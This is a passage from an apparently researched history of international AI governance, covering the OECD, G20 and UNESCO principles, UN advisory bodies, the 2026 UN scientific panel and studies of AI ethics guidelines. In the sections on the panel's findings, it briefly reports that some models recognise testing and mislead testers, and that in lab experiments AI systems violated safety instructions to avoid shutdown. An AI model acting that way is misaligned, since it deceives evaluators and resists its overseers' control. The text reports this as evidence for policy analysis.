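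The OECD's principles may have omitted control because governments in early 2019 did not consider losing control of AI a current problem. Two other explanations are possible but not very convincing, because the OECD later added a clause on control to the same principles, for the same audience. One is that Japan's guidelines were for developers, while the OECD's principles also apply to a hospital or bank that buys an AI system and can do little about its inner workings. The other is that 36 governments had to accept the OECD's text, which favoured broad wording.

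### From the OECD to the G20

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and used it to bring the principles to more countries. The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which was among the 42 countries that had adopted the OECD's text, though Russia had sent two members to the expert group. Negotiators first discussed the principles in a working group on the digital economy. At the Osaka summit in June, about five weeks after the OECD adopted its principles, the G20's leaders "welcomed" a set of AI principles drawn from them.

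Perset called the two sets of principles "similar". Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 talks, corrected her, saying they were "identical". He also said it had been impressive to reach agreement with the Chinese government.

In the same session Robert Strayer, an American diplomat, praised the OECD principles as expressing values that democracies share. He contrasted them with authoritarian uses of AI, and accused China of using facial recognition to identify people and send them to camps. A Chinese speaker said a little later that her country's principles were based on similar concepts. Five months earlier, both governments had welcomed a text that calls for respect for human rights and democratic values.

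The agreement was still useful because it gave officials from rival governments a shared list to refer to. But if the American accusation is right, a government could welcome the principles and grossly violate one of them without leaving the group. Soft law spreads quickly partly because governments give up little by agreeing to it. For the same reason, their agreement is poor evidence of what they will do, and including controllability in the list would not have changed that.

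### The off switch returns

The OECD has changed its text twice. On 16 October 2023 the committee approved a new definition of an AI system, and the OECD's council adopted it on 8 November. The new definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and omits the words "human-defined", so it no longer assumes that people always define a system's objectives. The OECD says the change clarifies the definition and extends it to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Under the new definition, systems also differ in how far they adapt after people start using them.

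The larger revision, on 3 May 2024, added a clause to the safety principle calling for mechanisms to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Japan's guidelines had similarly mentioned shutdown and repair seven years earlier.

The immediate reason for the revision was probably discussion among governments rather than Japan's draft. In the report that proposed the revision, the OECD (2024) discusses the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems" under this principle and calls it a key topic of the AI safety summit that Britain held in November 2023. The researchers who had raised the risk in 2015 and 2016 helped draw attention to it, but the OECD acted only once ministers were discussing it.

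The new clause is useful to people whether or not they worry about long-term risk, because a faulty medical program also needs an off switch. An override is easy to build for a system that doesn't resist being stopped. But the clause gives no test for whether one would work on a system that does resist, the problem that Russell and colleagues had wanted researchers to study. It also applies only "as appropriate", and each country or company will decide what that means.

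### UNESCO's longer route

In 2019, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology published a preliminary study that concentrated on UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture and communication. According to a draft from UNESCO (2020), the General Conference, where all member states sit, told the director-general in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI and submit it in 2021.

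UNESCO's director-general appointed an expert group in March 2020, just as the pandemic made in-person meetings impossible. The experts worked online for about six weeks, from the end of March until early May. A working document, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), was ready by 10 April, and the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) is dated 15 May. Public consultation and negotiation among governments took another eighteen months, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.

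The Recommendation is much longer than the OECD's and in places stricter. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, neither of which the OECD's principles mention. It also holds that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. A plausible explanation for why the text is stricter, even though more governments negotiated it, is that a government can easily accept a ban in a non-binding text, even if it uses AI in the way the text opposes.

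UNESCO's Recommendation adds little on long-term risk to the OECD's 2019 text. The closest passage warns that AI could, in the long term, challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency, and so affect how they understand themselves. This is a philosophical concern that has little to do with whether engineers could stop a dangerous system. A more useful passage calls for a human to make the final determination where a decision may have effects that are hard to reverse. This would be a significant safeguard if applied to the decision to release a very capable AI system, but the passage seems to have been written for decisions made by AI systems.

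UNESCO's mandate probably explains much of why it gave little attention to long-term AI risk. At the Internet Governance Forum, Sasha Rubel of UNESCO described its priorities as education, cultural diversity, access to information, gender equality and Africa. Each of these already had staff and supporters in the organisation, while long-term risk had neither at UNESCO or at ITU.

### Speed and legitimacy

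The OECD adopted its AI principles a year after deciding to draft them, while UNESCO took two years to do the same with its own text. This difference in speed matters more when a text needs changing. The OECD's council can adopt a new definition within weeks of a committee's approval, whereas UNESCO's General Conference normally meets only every two years. The OECD revised its principles twice in the roughly eighteen months after ChatGPT's release.

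The OECD moved quickly, but with a narrower membership. In November 2019 Perset showed a map of the countries that the OECD and G20 principles covered, and said that regions such as Africa "have not been closely involved in the process yet". South Africa, a G20 member, was the only African country covered. A Kenyan minister could reasonably ask why Kenya should follow principles that others had written and then presented as a global reference point. Developing countries had once objected to the IPCC on the same grounds.

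UNESCO could answer that question better, because Kenya had a vote. But the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023, so it did not negotiate the Recommendation as a member. (It announced in 2025 that it would leave again.) At the OECD, three American officials had sat on the expert group. For most questions about AI ethics, a text negotiated without the United States may still have more legitimacy than one negotiated without most of Africa, but long-term risk is difficult to address without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

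The OECD and UNESCO also cooperated. A senior UNESCO official sat on the OECD's expert group, and Rubel said that UNESCO wanted to build on the OECD's work. The OECD's principles could spread first, and UNESCO's negotiations gave many more governments a chance to say what they thought was missing.

### What is known of compliance

An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their best to follow it. Such texts can influence national law, as the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines underlie many national privacy laws. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO can punish a government for ignoring its text on AI, so the available evidence of compliance comes mainly from what governments report.

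The OECD's 2024 report is the fullest account of how countries have applied its AI principles. By the end of 2023, 46 countries had signed up to the principles, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. Of these, 41 had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. For many of the principles, the OECD concludes that "evidence indicates progress".

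These figures show a lot of AI activity. They are weaker evidence of compliance, because governments supply the entries themselves and many would have written an AI strategy anyway. The OECD's examples for robustness, security and safety include Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions by federal institutions, a planned data dictionary in Türkiye, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. The car laws address a real safety problem, but the countries needed them anyway once such cars appeared on their roads. None of the examples concerns losing control of an advanced system.

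The OECD also sent governments a questionnaire. Most respondents were positive about the principles, but some found them hard to turn into practical measures, and several thought that managing the risks would also require regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective for the most advanced systems. The OECD reports that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, but only seven respondents answered that question.

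The OECD's influence is clearer where others borrowed its wording. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. The definition has legal force in the Act because it determines which systems the law covers. It was easier to adopt exactly than a principle such as safety, which every government can claim to respect. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on its principles for their national strategies.

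UNESCO's members have to report on what they do with its recommendations. UNESCO has also helped dozens of countries assess their laws, institutions and skills with a questionnaire called the Readiness Assessment Methodology. It measures whether a country is prepared to apply the Recommendation, so a country can score well even if its police use AI for mass surveillance. The OECD has planned a similar self-assessment tool, which it describes as a way for countries to compare their policies with the OECD's principles.

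The OECD's next full review of its AI principles is due by 2029. After that, its committee has to report only every ten years.

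## From early proposals to a standing scientific panel on AI

Leading AI systems can change a lot in a few months, much faster than the OECD will review its principles, so governments need another way to find out what those systems can do. One option is a standing scientific panel, a permanent body that assesses the evidence on a subject for all governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Huw Price asked the British government for a permanent advisory body in 2016, and a year later in Geneva, Xue Lan suggested a "global knowledge alliance". A UN panel of this kind first met in March 2026.

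### A climate panel for AI

In December 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, the G7 would set up the panel, modeled on the IPCC. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, expected it to help address ethical problems that AI would raise.

The proposed AI panel only weakly resembled the IPCC. Almost every government belongs to the IPCC, whereas seven rich democracies would have founded the AI panel. Reviewing scientific evidence can also show how fast the planet is warming, but it cannot settle ethical disputes about AI.

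Just over a year later, the planned panel had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and every G7 country except the United States had agreed to take part. The Indian news site The Quint reported that Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, acknowledged that the Trump administration had been sceptical of AI regulation and of multilateral approaches in general.

The United States ended its boycott of the partnership in May 2020 and gave China as the reason. *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press report carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, quotes Kratsios accusing China of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties. He wanted democracies to agree on shared principles as a counterweight, and complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global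 AI partnership* (2020) dates the formal launch to 28 May, with all G7 countries taking part.

Fourteen countries and the European Union issued the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 15 June. India, Mexico and Singapore were among them, but China was not. The founders committed themselves to AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values", as described in the OECD's recommendation.

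The United States had joined GPAI to counter China, which made it a poor substitute for a panel like the one on climate change, because it could hardly give both countries a common account of the evidence. GPAI was also narrower in function. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes it as a body of 28 countries and the EU that researched a range of AI issues and tried to connect theory with practice. It did not regularly assess everything scientists knew about AI. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI.

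### The panel on digital cooperation

The Secretary-General's first board of scientists had finished in 2016 without a finding on AI. In July 2018 António Guterres, Ban Ki-moon's successor, appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. It had 20 members and was chaired by Melinda Gates, the philanthropist, and Jack Ma, who co-founded the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Guterres asked the panel how governments, companies and others could work together on the effects of digital technology, and how this cooperation could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. The panel therefore had to cover mobile banking, online abuse, taxation and cyberattacks as well as AI. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford had sent their submission in response to the panel's open call.

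The panel published its report, the United Nations' *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the following June. Its main recommendation on AI was that designers should build what it called autonomous intelligent systems so that people can get an explanation of the systems' decisions, and that humans should be accountable for their use. It called for audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards. The panel also wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines", and supported Guterres's call for a ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

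The panel's reasoning was mainly legal. Courts assume they can trace a decision to a person, but with an autonomous system the responsible person might be the developer, whoever chose the training data, or whoever deployed it. If nobody can explain the decision, all of them may escape responsibility. This argument works well for a program that refuses someone a loan but is less helpful for a system that might resist control. An auditor needs a standard to check against, and in 2019 engineers had no agreed test for whether a very capable system would resist being switched off.

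None of the panel's recommendations mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or loss of human control. The members came closest when they noted that future breakthroughs in AI could "dramatically shift the balance of power", which gave governments a reason for secrecy. They also suggested that a UN technology envoy could look out for "over-the-horizon concerns". As with the first board of scientists, the emphasis on development goals probably explains much of this omission. The panel had to consider how to connect half the world to the internet, so it had little reason to give its limited space to systems that did not exist.

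The members could not agree on how the world should organise digital cooperation, so the United Nations report offers three options:

- **Internet Governance Forum Plus** would strengthen the UN's existing forum on internet policy. It would gain a unit to develop policy proposals, a help desk for governments, and an observatory to monitor trends.
- **Distributed co-governance** would copy the volunteer networks that write the internet's technical standards. Companies, officials and experts would design voluntary rules, which governments could turn into law if they wished.
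- **A digital commons architecture** would divide the work into subjects, each led by a UN agency, an industry or academic group, or another forum. They would report to an annual meeting that could give guidance but not make rules.

All three options would mainly have produced rules or guidance. The observatory was the closest to a scientific panel, but it would have covered digital policy in general. The members saw a need for better evidence, complaining that estimates of the size of the AI market in 2025 ranged from $60 billion to $17 trillion and that cybercrime figures were similarly unreliable. They mentioned the French and Canadian proposal only in a list of existing initiatives. They formally recommended that Guterres hold consultations on the three options.

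### Why the advisory body took three years

Guterres responded in June 2020 with a roadmap, in which he announced an advisory body on global AI cooperation. Its members would come from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. He did not form it until October 2023.

Part of the delay was probably administrative. The technology envoy was the natural person to organise the body, but the first one went on leave within days of his appointment in January 2021. Guterres did not name a successor until June 2022, when he chose Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat who had helped lead the secretariat of the digital cooperation panel and chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons. The pandemic also made it harder to start anything new, and GPAI already seemed to be doing similar work.

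The vacancy explains at most part of the delay, because another sixteen months passed after Gill's appointment. A better explanation is that most governments did not see AI cooperation as urgent until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following autumn, Britain was about to hold a summit on AI safety, and the UN risked being left out of a subject it had claimed in 2020. Guterres launched the advisory body on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but ChatGPT and the summit explain it much better than the roadmap does.

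The UN's advisory body on AI had 39 members. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report's first recommendation was to create an international scientific panel on AI.

Governments were already discussing a scientific panel before the final report came out, as part of negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues wrote that recent drafts of the compact included a panel with annual assessments, and noted that this matched a recommendation in the interim report. The interim report may therefore have influenced the negotiators, while the final one gave public support to an idea they had largely accepted. Governments adopted the compact a few days after the final report, and the UN General Assembly established the panel in resolution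 79/325 in August 2025.

### Who sits on the panel and who controls it

The negotiators argued mostly about independence. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a slight link to the panel, so they could guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to practical support, because its agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI.

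The resulting resolution was vague. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's chairs have to devise such rules themselves while also producing a report every year.

Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the panel had more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 of them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from Africa, which had little part in the OECD's and G20's principles.

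The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who did not consider human-level AI close in 2017 but has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn about losing control of it. The General Assembly required expertise in several fields, including technical AI, safety, policy and ethics, so the panel is not limited to members concerned with long-term risk.

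The panel's independence has limits. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He also says governments preferred to draw the secretariat from several agencies rather than entrust it to the UN's digital technology office. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat under Gill, and staff from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO serve as rapporteurs. The UN University helps with drafting, and those staff answer to the panel on content. This is a reasonable safeguard, but 40 members who mostly meet online will still depend heavily on whoever prepares their papers.

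The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must publish an annual report that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive, and it may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The General Assembly confined it to the "non-military domain", so it does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. This keeps it out of the disputes that have slowed the weapons talks in Geneva. But an army could also lose control of an AI system, and governments still have no comparable source of shared evidence on that risk.

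### What the panel found about losing control

The United Nations panel first met in New York at the start of March 2026. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, it published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers farming, schools, jobs, languages and children's rights as well as severe risks. The panel states that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.

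Developers normally test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. But some models can now recognise when they are being tested, and some have misled the people testing them. A model that did both could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. The panel argues that a good result would then be weak evidence of safety, and that harder tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. It thinks researchers also need to look inside models and keep monitoring them after release.

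In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This gives some support to the prediction by Russell, Soares and others in 2015 and 2016 that capable systems might do so. The experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but researchers designed the situations in which it occurred, so the results provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The panel adds that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating, but does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

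The panel writes that methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, citing a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and three co-authors. The citation shows that an idea from a small institute outside mainstream AI research has become respectable enough for a UN scientific report. But a 2015 paper cannot show which methods existed in 2026, and a sceptic could fairly have asked for a newer source.

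The United Nations panel also discusses the use of AI to build better AI. On a set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human experts on work of up to two hours, though they succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel warns that these results are already out of date and are a minimum. It reports that AI developers use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. In 2018, the EU's expert group had placed self-improving AI in "the very distant future". The UN panel still lists fully self-improving agents as a long-term possibility, but it treats the first steps towards them as a present concern.

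The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which used AI to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders used the model in these cases, but an attacker could use the same ability to break in. Mozilla's separate figures are particularly useful because Anthropic had an interest in making its model look impressive.

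The panel is more cautious about biological weapons. It says AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous engineered organisms, but it includes the size of this risk among the questions science cannot yet answer. That list of examples does not include loss of control, although the panel relies heavily on laboratory evidence for that risk too. Listing both would have been more consistent. The report does not discuss human extinction, and it mentions AGI and superintelligence only as terms people have used for AI. Its preferred word for the worst outcomes is "catastrophic", which does not specify how many people would die.

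### Advice, advocacy and speed

The panel does not always keep to its non-prescriptive mandate. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. These are judgements about what governments should do. The co-chairs went further when they presented the findings. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high". Bengio kept closer to the evidence, saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

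The acceptable level of risk depends on values as well as evidence. The UN's committee on atomic radiation leaves safety standards to others and would probably have avoided Ressa's phrase. The phrase helped get the report noticed, but governments that dislike the findings can now more easily call the panel an advocate.

Three months was also very little time. The summary of the United Nations report states that automated chemistry laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. A later chapter says they produced over ten times as much data, a much weaker claim, because a laboratory can collect more data without a matching increase in discoveries. The summary also compares new jobs in 2018 with those of 1945, while the economics chapter gives 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States. Neither mistake affects the findings on control, but a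 longer outside review should catch such mistakes, and these appear in the part that busy officials are most likely to read.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UN panel followed an earlier attempt at a global assessment. At its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI risks, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Bengio also chaired that report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

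*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, appeared in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment on the text but not block any of it. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the report's secretariat.

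The main features of the two AI assessments and the IPCC compare as follows:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments, which appoint scientists to write the reports | Over 100 experts, advised by nominees of 29 nations and three international bodies | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Scope | The science and effects of climate change, and possible responses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
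| Approval of text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The independent experts decide | The panel decides by "broad consensus" |
| Usual interval | Five to seven years | About a year | One year, with briefs in between |

The safety report's narrow scope lets its writers examine a few dangers in depth but limits its appeal. Pouget and colleagues point out that the interim version left out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos or news, which were already affecting societies. It also left out the benefits of AI, which many governments care about at least as much as the risks. The Irish representative called the tone "excessively negative" in a short published dissent. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone set the rules.

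The UN panel answers most of these objections. It covers benefits, includes many more developing countries, and presents itself as balanced between optimism and pessimism. But loss of control is now one topic among dozens, and there is much less detail on how researchers test for deception.

The two reports broadly agree about the danger. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may rely on poor evidence, while those that wait may act too late. The agreement carries some weight because two separate groups of experts endorsed these conclusions, but it is weaker confirmation than it appears because they did not work from independent bodies of research. Bengio helped to lead both reports, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 safety report.

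### Should governments approve the text?

Before the UN settled on its design, Pouget and colleagues recommended almost the opposite. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. A separate body would publish a faster, annual report on advanced AI, written mainly by independent scientists. They suggested that the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes could host it. They worried that a purely scientific process at the UN would dilute the material on severe risks and still fail to win governments' support.

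The case for approval is that officials who take part have to read the findings, argue about them and report back to their ministries, which makes their governments more likely to understand and use the result. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, gave negotiators a common basis for the climate convention they agreed on two years later. Pouget and colleagues also credit line-by-line approval with bringing later findings directly into national and international policies.

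Approval commits governments less firmly than this suggests. In October 2018 the IPCC's members approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Katowice, four of those members (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

Governments can also remove what they dislike. When they approved a summary on reducing emissions in April 2014, they took out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full report kept the charts, but far fewer people read it. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of agreement. Oweke thinks approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN's biodiversity panel, where governments usually examine the summary less closely, takes about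 three years to complete an assessment.

Delay matters far more for AI than for climate change. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would increase more than a thousandfold in the six years between IPCC reports. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but an AI report published on that timetable could easily describe systems that people had stopped using years before.

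Approval by consensus would also be especially risky for findings about control. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Both governments would have a reason to soften any sentence that might justify limits on their companies, and either could do so alone. The weapons talks and the EU's expert group had already shown how easily a few determined objectors can weaken a text that needs unanimous agreement.

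On balance, the General Assembly was right not to give governments a veto. The dilution that Pouget and colleagues feared has only partly happened, since the warning about control is brief but appears plainly in the summary. Their concern about political support is more serious. No government has had to say whether it accepts the panel's findings, and officials who took no part in writing them can set them aside with little consequence.

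The panel could reduce this problem without giving up control of its text. IPCC governments comment on drafts before they approve anything. The AI panel could also invite written comments and publish its replies, so a government that disputed a finding would have to explain why. This would take much less time than negotiating every line, and outside reviewers might catch mistakes like those in the first summary.

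The panel presented its preliminary report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting created by the same resolution. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the next annual report will go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. By then the members will have worked together for more than a year, so a three-month deadline will no longer be a reason for weak review.

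## Evidence of influence and its limits

In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel told governments that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were lacking. Bostrom had warned diplomats in New York about the same problem almost eleven years earlier, but the order of events does not show that his warning led to the panel's. Advisers can rarely show that their words had an effect, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded about his centre's submissions. Some researchers have instead collected evidence from many documents or many officials, which at least avoids relying on one adviser's account.

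### Existential risk in UN documents

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) examined documents in the UN Digital Library. They found 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 concerned nuclear war. AI accounts for at most the remaining 30, which also include any mentions of other dangers, such as supervolcanoes and engineered diseases, and of existential risk in general.

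The count is good evidence that "existential risk" was not part of ordinary UN language by 2020. It is weaker evidence that the UN ignored the dangers of AI, because people can discuss a danger without using the phrase. UNIDIR's 2016 paper on how autonomous weapons could fail is entirely about AI safety, and its argument does not depend on human extinction. A count can also include uses of the phrase that differ from Bostrom's meaning, as when the Secretary-General called large-scale disinformation an "existential risk to humanity" in 2021.

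Nuclear weapons are as old as the UN, so diplomats had 75 years to write about them, compared with about five for advanced AI. A count by year would have been fairer. Counting also gives a passing remark the same weight as a long discussion and misses much of what advisers said at side events.

Even a perfect count of documents would measure attention rather than influence. If mentions of AI had risen after 2015, the cause could have been Bostrom's speech or AlphaGo's victory. Boyd and Wilson instead argued that the UN paid too little attention to these threats and that member states should press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as they already do on nuclear war and asteroids. That conclusion also depends on how likely each threat is, which a count of documents cannot establish.

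### Safety in lists of AI principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich made the best-known comparison of AI principles in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). They analysed 84 documents, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016, and found eleven principles, none of which was in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

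"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" counted safety under "non-maleficence", the principle of doing no harm, which appeared in 60 documents. This is weak evidence that safety researchers had influence, because the category also covers security, precaution and protection in general, and the documents mostly understood harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. A company's promise to protect customer records from hackers could count. The number of documents that discussed keeping AI systems under human control must be lower than 60, perhaps much lower.

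*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines, including those of the White House, the EU's expert group, the OECD and the Beijing academy. Fifteen covered safety or cybersecurity, which Hagendorff put in one category, and twelve covered human oversight, control or auditing. None discussed "a malevolent AGI or existential threats", which he thought was the most striking omission.

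Hagendorff's claim is wrong about his own sample, which includes the White House report and the Asilomar principles. The White House report has four paragraphs on long-term risk. The Asilomar principles appear on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 22 requires strict control of AI systems that improve or copy themselves. Hagendorff counted an issue if a document gave it at least a paragraph, or mentioned it briefly in a text made up of brief mentions. The White House report meets the first criterion, and the Asilomar principles, at 646 words, meet the second. Limiting the claim to "malevolent" AI would not make it correct, because he also said that no guideline discussed existential threats.

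These documents rarely discussed long-term risk at any length. Hagendorff suggested that this was because computer scientists wrote most of them, and that fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. That explanation was already doubtful in 2019, since Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei were both AI researchers who worried about long-term risk.

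A later and larger comparison shows how difficult it is to count documents about long-term risk. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) sorted 200 documents from 37 countries by whether they dealt with present problems, future ones or both. The "both" category includes existential risk, but also autonomous weapons, lost jobs and the environment, so a government paper on retraining workers could be counted with one on superintelligence.

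Corrêa and colleagues also criticised the earlier comparisons for using small samples, choosing documents by their popularity, and not releasing data in a form that others could check. One of those comparisons, by Jessica Fjeld and others, found "human control of technology" in 69 per cent of 36 documents. That figure alone is weak evidence of attention to long-term risk, because human control can also mean a person's say over an individual decision, as it did in the OECD's 2019 principles.

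Citations give a rough idea of which texts people went on to use. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* covers 110 Chinese academic works that referred to ethical guidelines. Forty cited the EU expert group's guidelines and 21 cited the principles of the Chinese science ministry's expert committee. The Beijing academy's principles, which named AGI and superintelligence, were less familiar to Chinese scholars than the ministry's, which did not. The EU group had clearly found readers far outside Europe. (So had Isaac Asimov, whose fictional Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37 of the works.)

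### Who wrote the principles

American organisations issued 20 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, and British organisations issued 14. Japan came next with four. No African or South American country had issued any, so those continents took part only through international organisations. Companies produced 19 documents and government agencies 18, while universities and research institutes together produced nine. Hagendorff found that 37.1 per cent of the named authors in his sample were women. Without three reports from AI Now, a research institute led by women, the share fell to 31.3 per cent.

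These figures describe who issued or signed the documents, which may differ from who sat on the expert groups. For example, industry held half the seats on the EU's group, while government representatives held most of the OECD's.

The balance between sectors helps explain some results but not others. Companies had enough seats on the EU group to resist its red lines, and Metzinger called the result "ethics washing". But two academics reportedly led the opposition to the group's passage on long-term risk. Including more countries would not necessarily have helped that passage. At the AI for Good summit, Moustapha Cissé used the needs of Ugandan farmers to argue that AI researchers had the wrong priorities. A more representative group might well have paid less attention to superintelligence, though that is not a reason to leave those countries out.

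Existential risk researchers were not representative either. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian" approach dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of future value, and rests on assumptions that most people don't share, such as the transhumanist hope of using technology to move beyond human limits. They consider it undemocratic for such a field to speak for humanity, especially when its views suit elites who are adding to the danger.

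This is a good objection to letting the field decide which futures governments should aim for. It is a weaker objection to the warning about losing control of AI, because people who aren't transhumanists can also want to avoid human extinction.

### What officials told interviewers

Documents can't show what officials thought of the advice they received. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews conducted between late 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants at the UN, the European Commission, the US Congress or the British government, and others worked for companies and civil society groups.

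Most interviewees doubted that governments could handle a global catastrophe. One who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to a large international crisis involving AI would be. An official with experience of international organisations said that civil servants respond to the news cycle, rival agencies and the mandates states give them, so they have little incentive to look at risk. Another interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who have time only for the next problem.

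Several interviewees still thought that one person could make a difference, mainly by influencing how people first discuss a subject. One with experience at the UN said "you can rarely make a difference on issues where political positions have already crystallised". This view supports the decision to raise AI early. But another interviewee thought that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders, and preferred the term "tail end risk mitigation".

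Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their 16 participants represent all policymakers. They found them through trusted contacts and recommendations, which gave them access to senior people but probably favoured those already interested in the subject. In their summary, they list individual action among the opportunities for better governance and report no new obstacles at the individual level. The participants influence policy for a living, so they may not judge their own impact accurately.

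### From *Our Common Agenda* to the warning of 2023

UN language changed noticeably the year after Boyd and Wilson's article. On 10 September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report that member states had requested for the UN's 75th anniversary. finm and ab (2021) note in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* that he used the terms "existential risk" and "long-termism". He proposed a special envoy for future generations, a "Futures Laboratory" to study long-term trends, and a report on global risks every five years.

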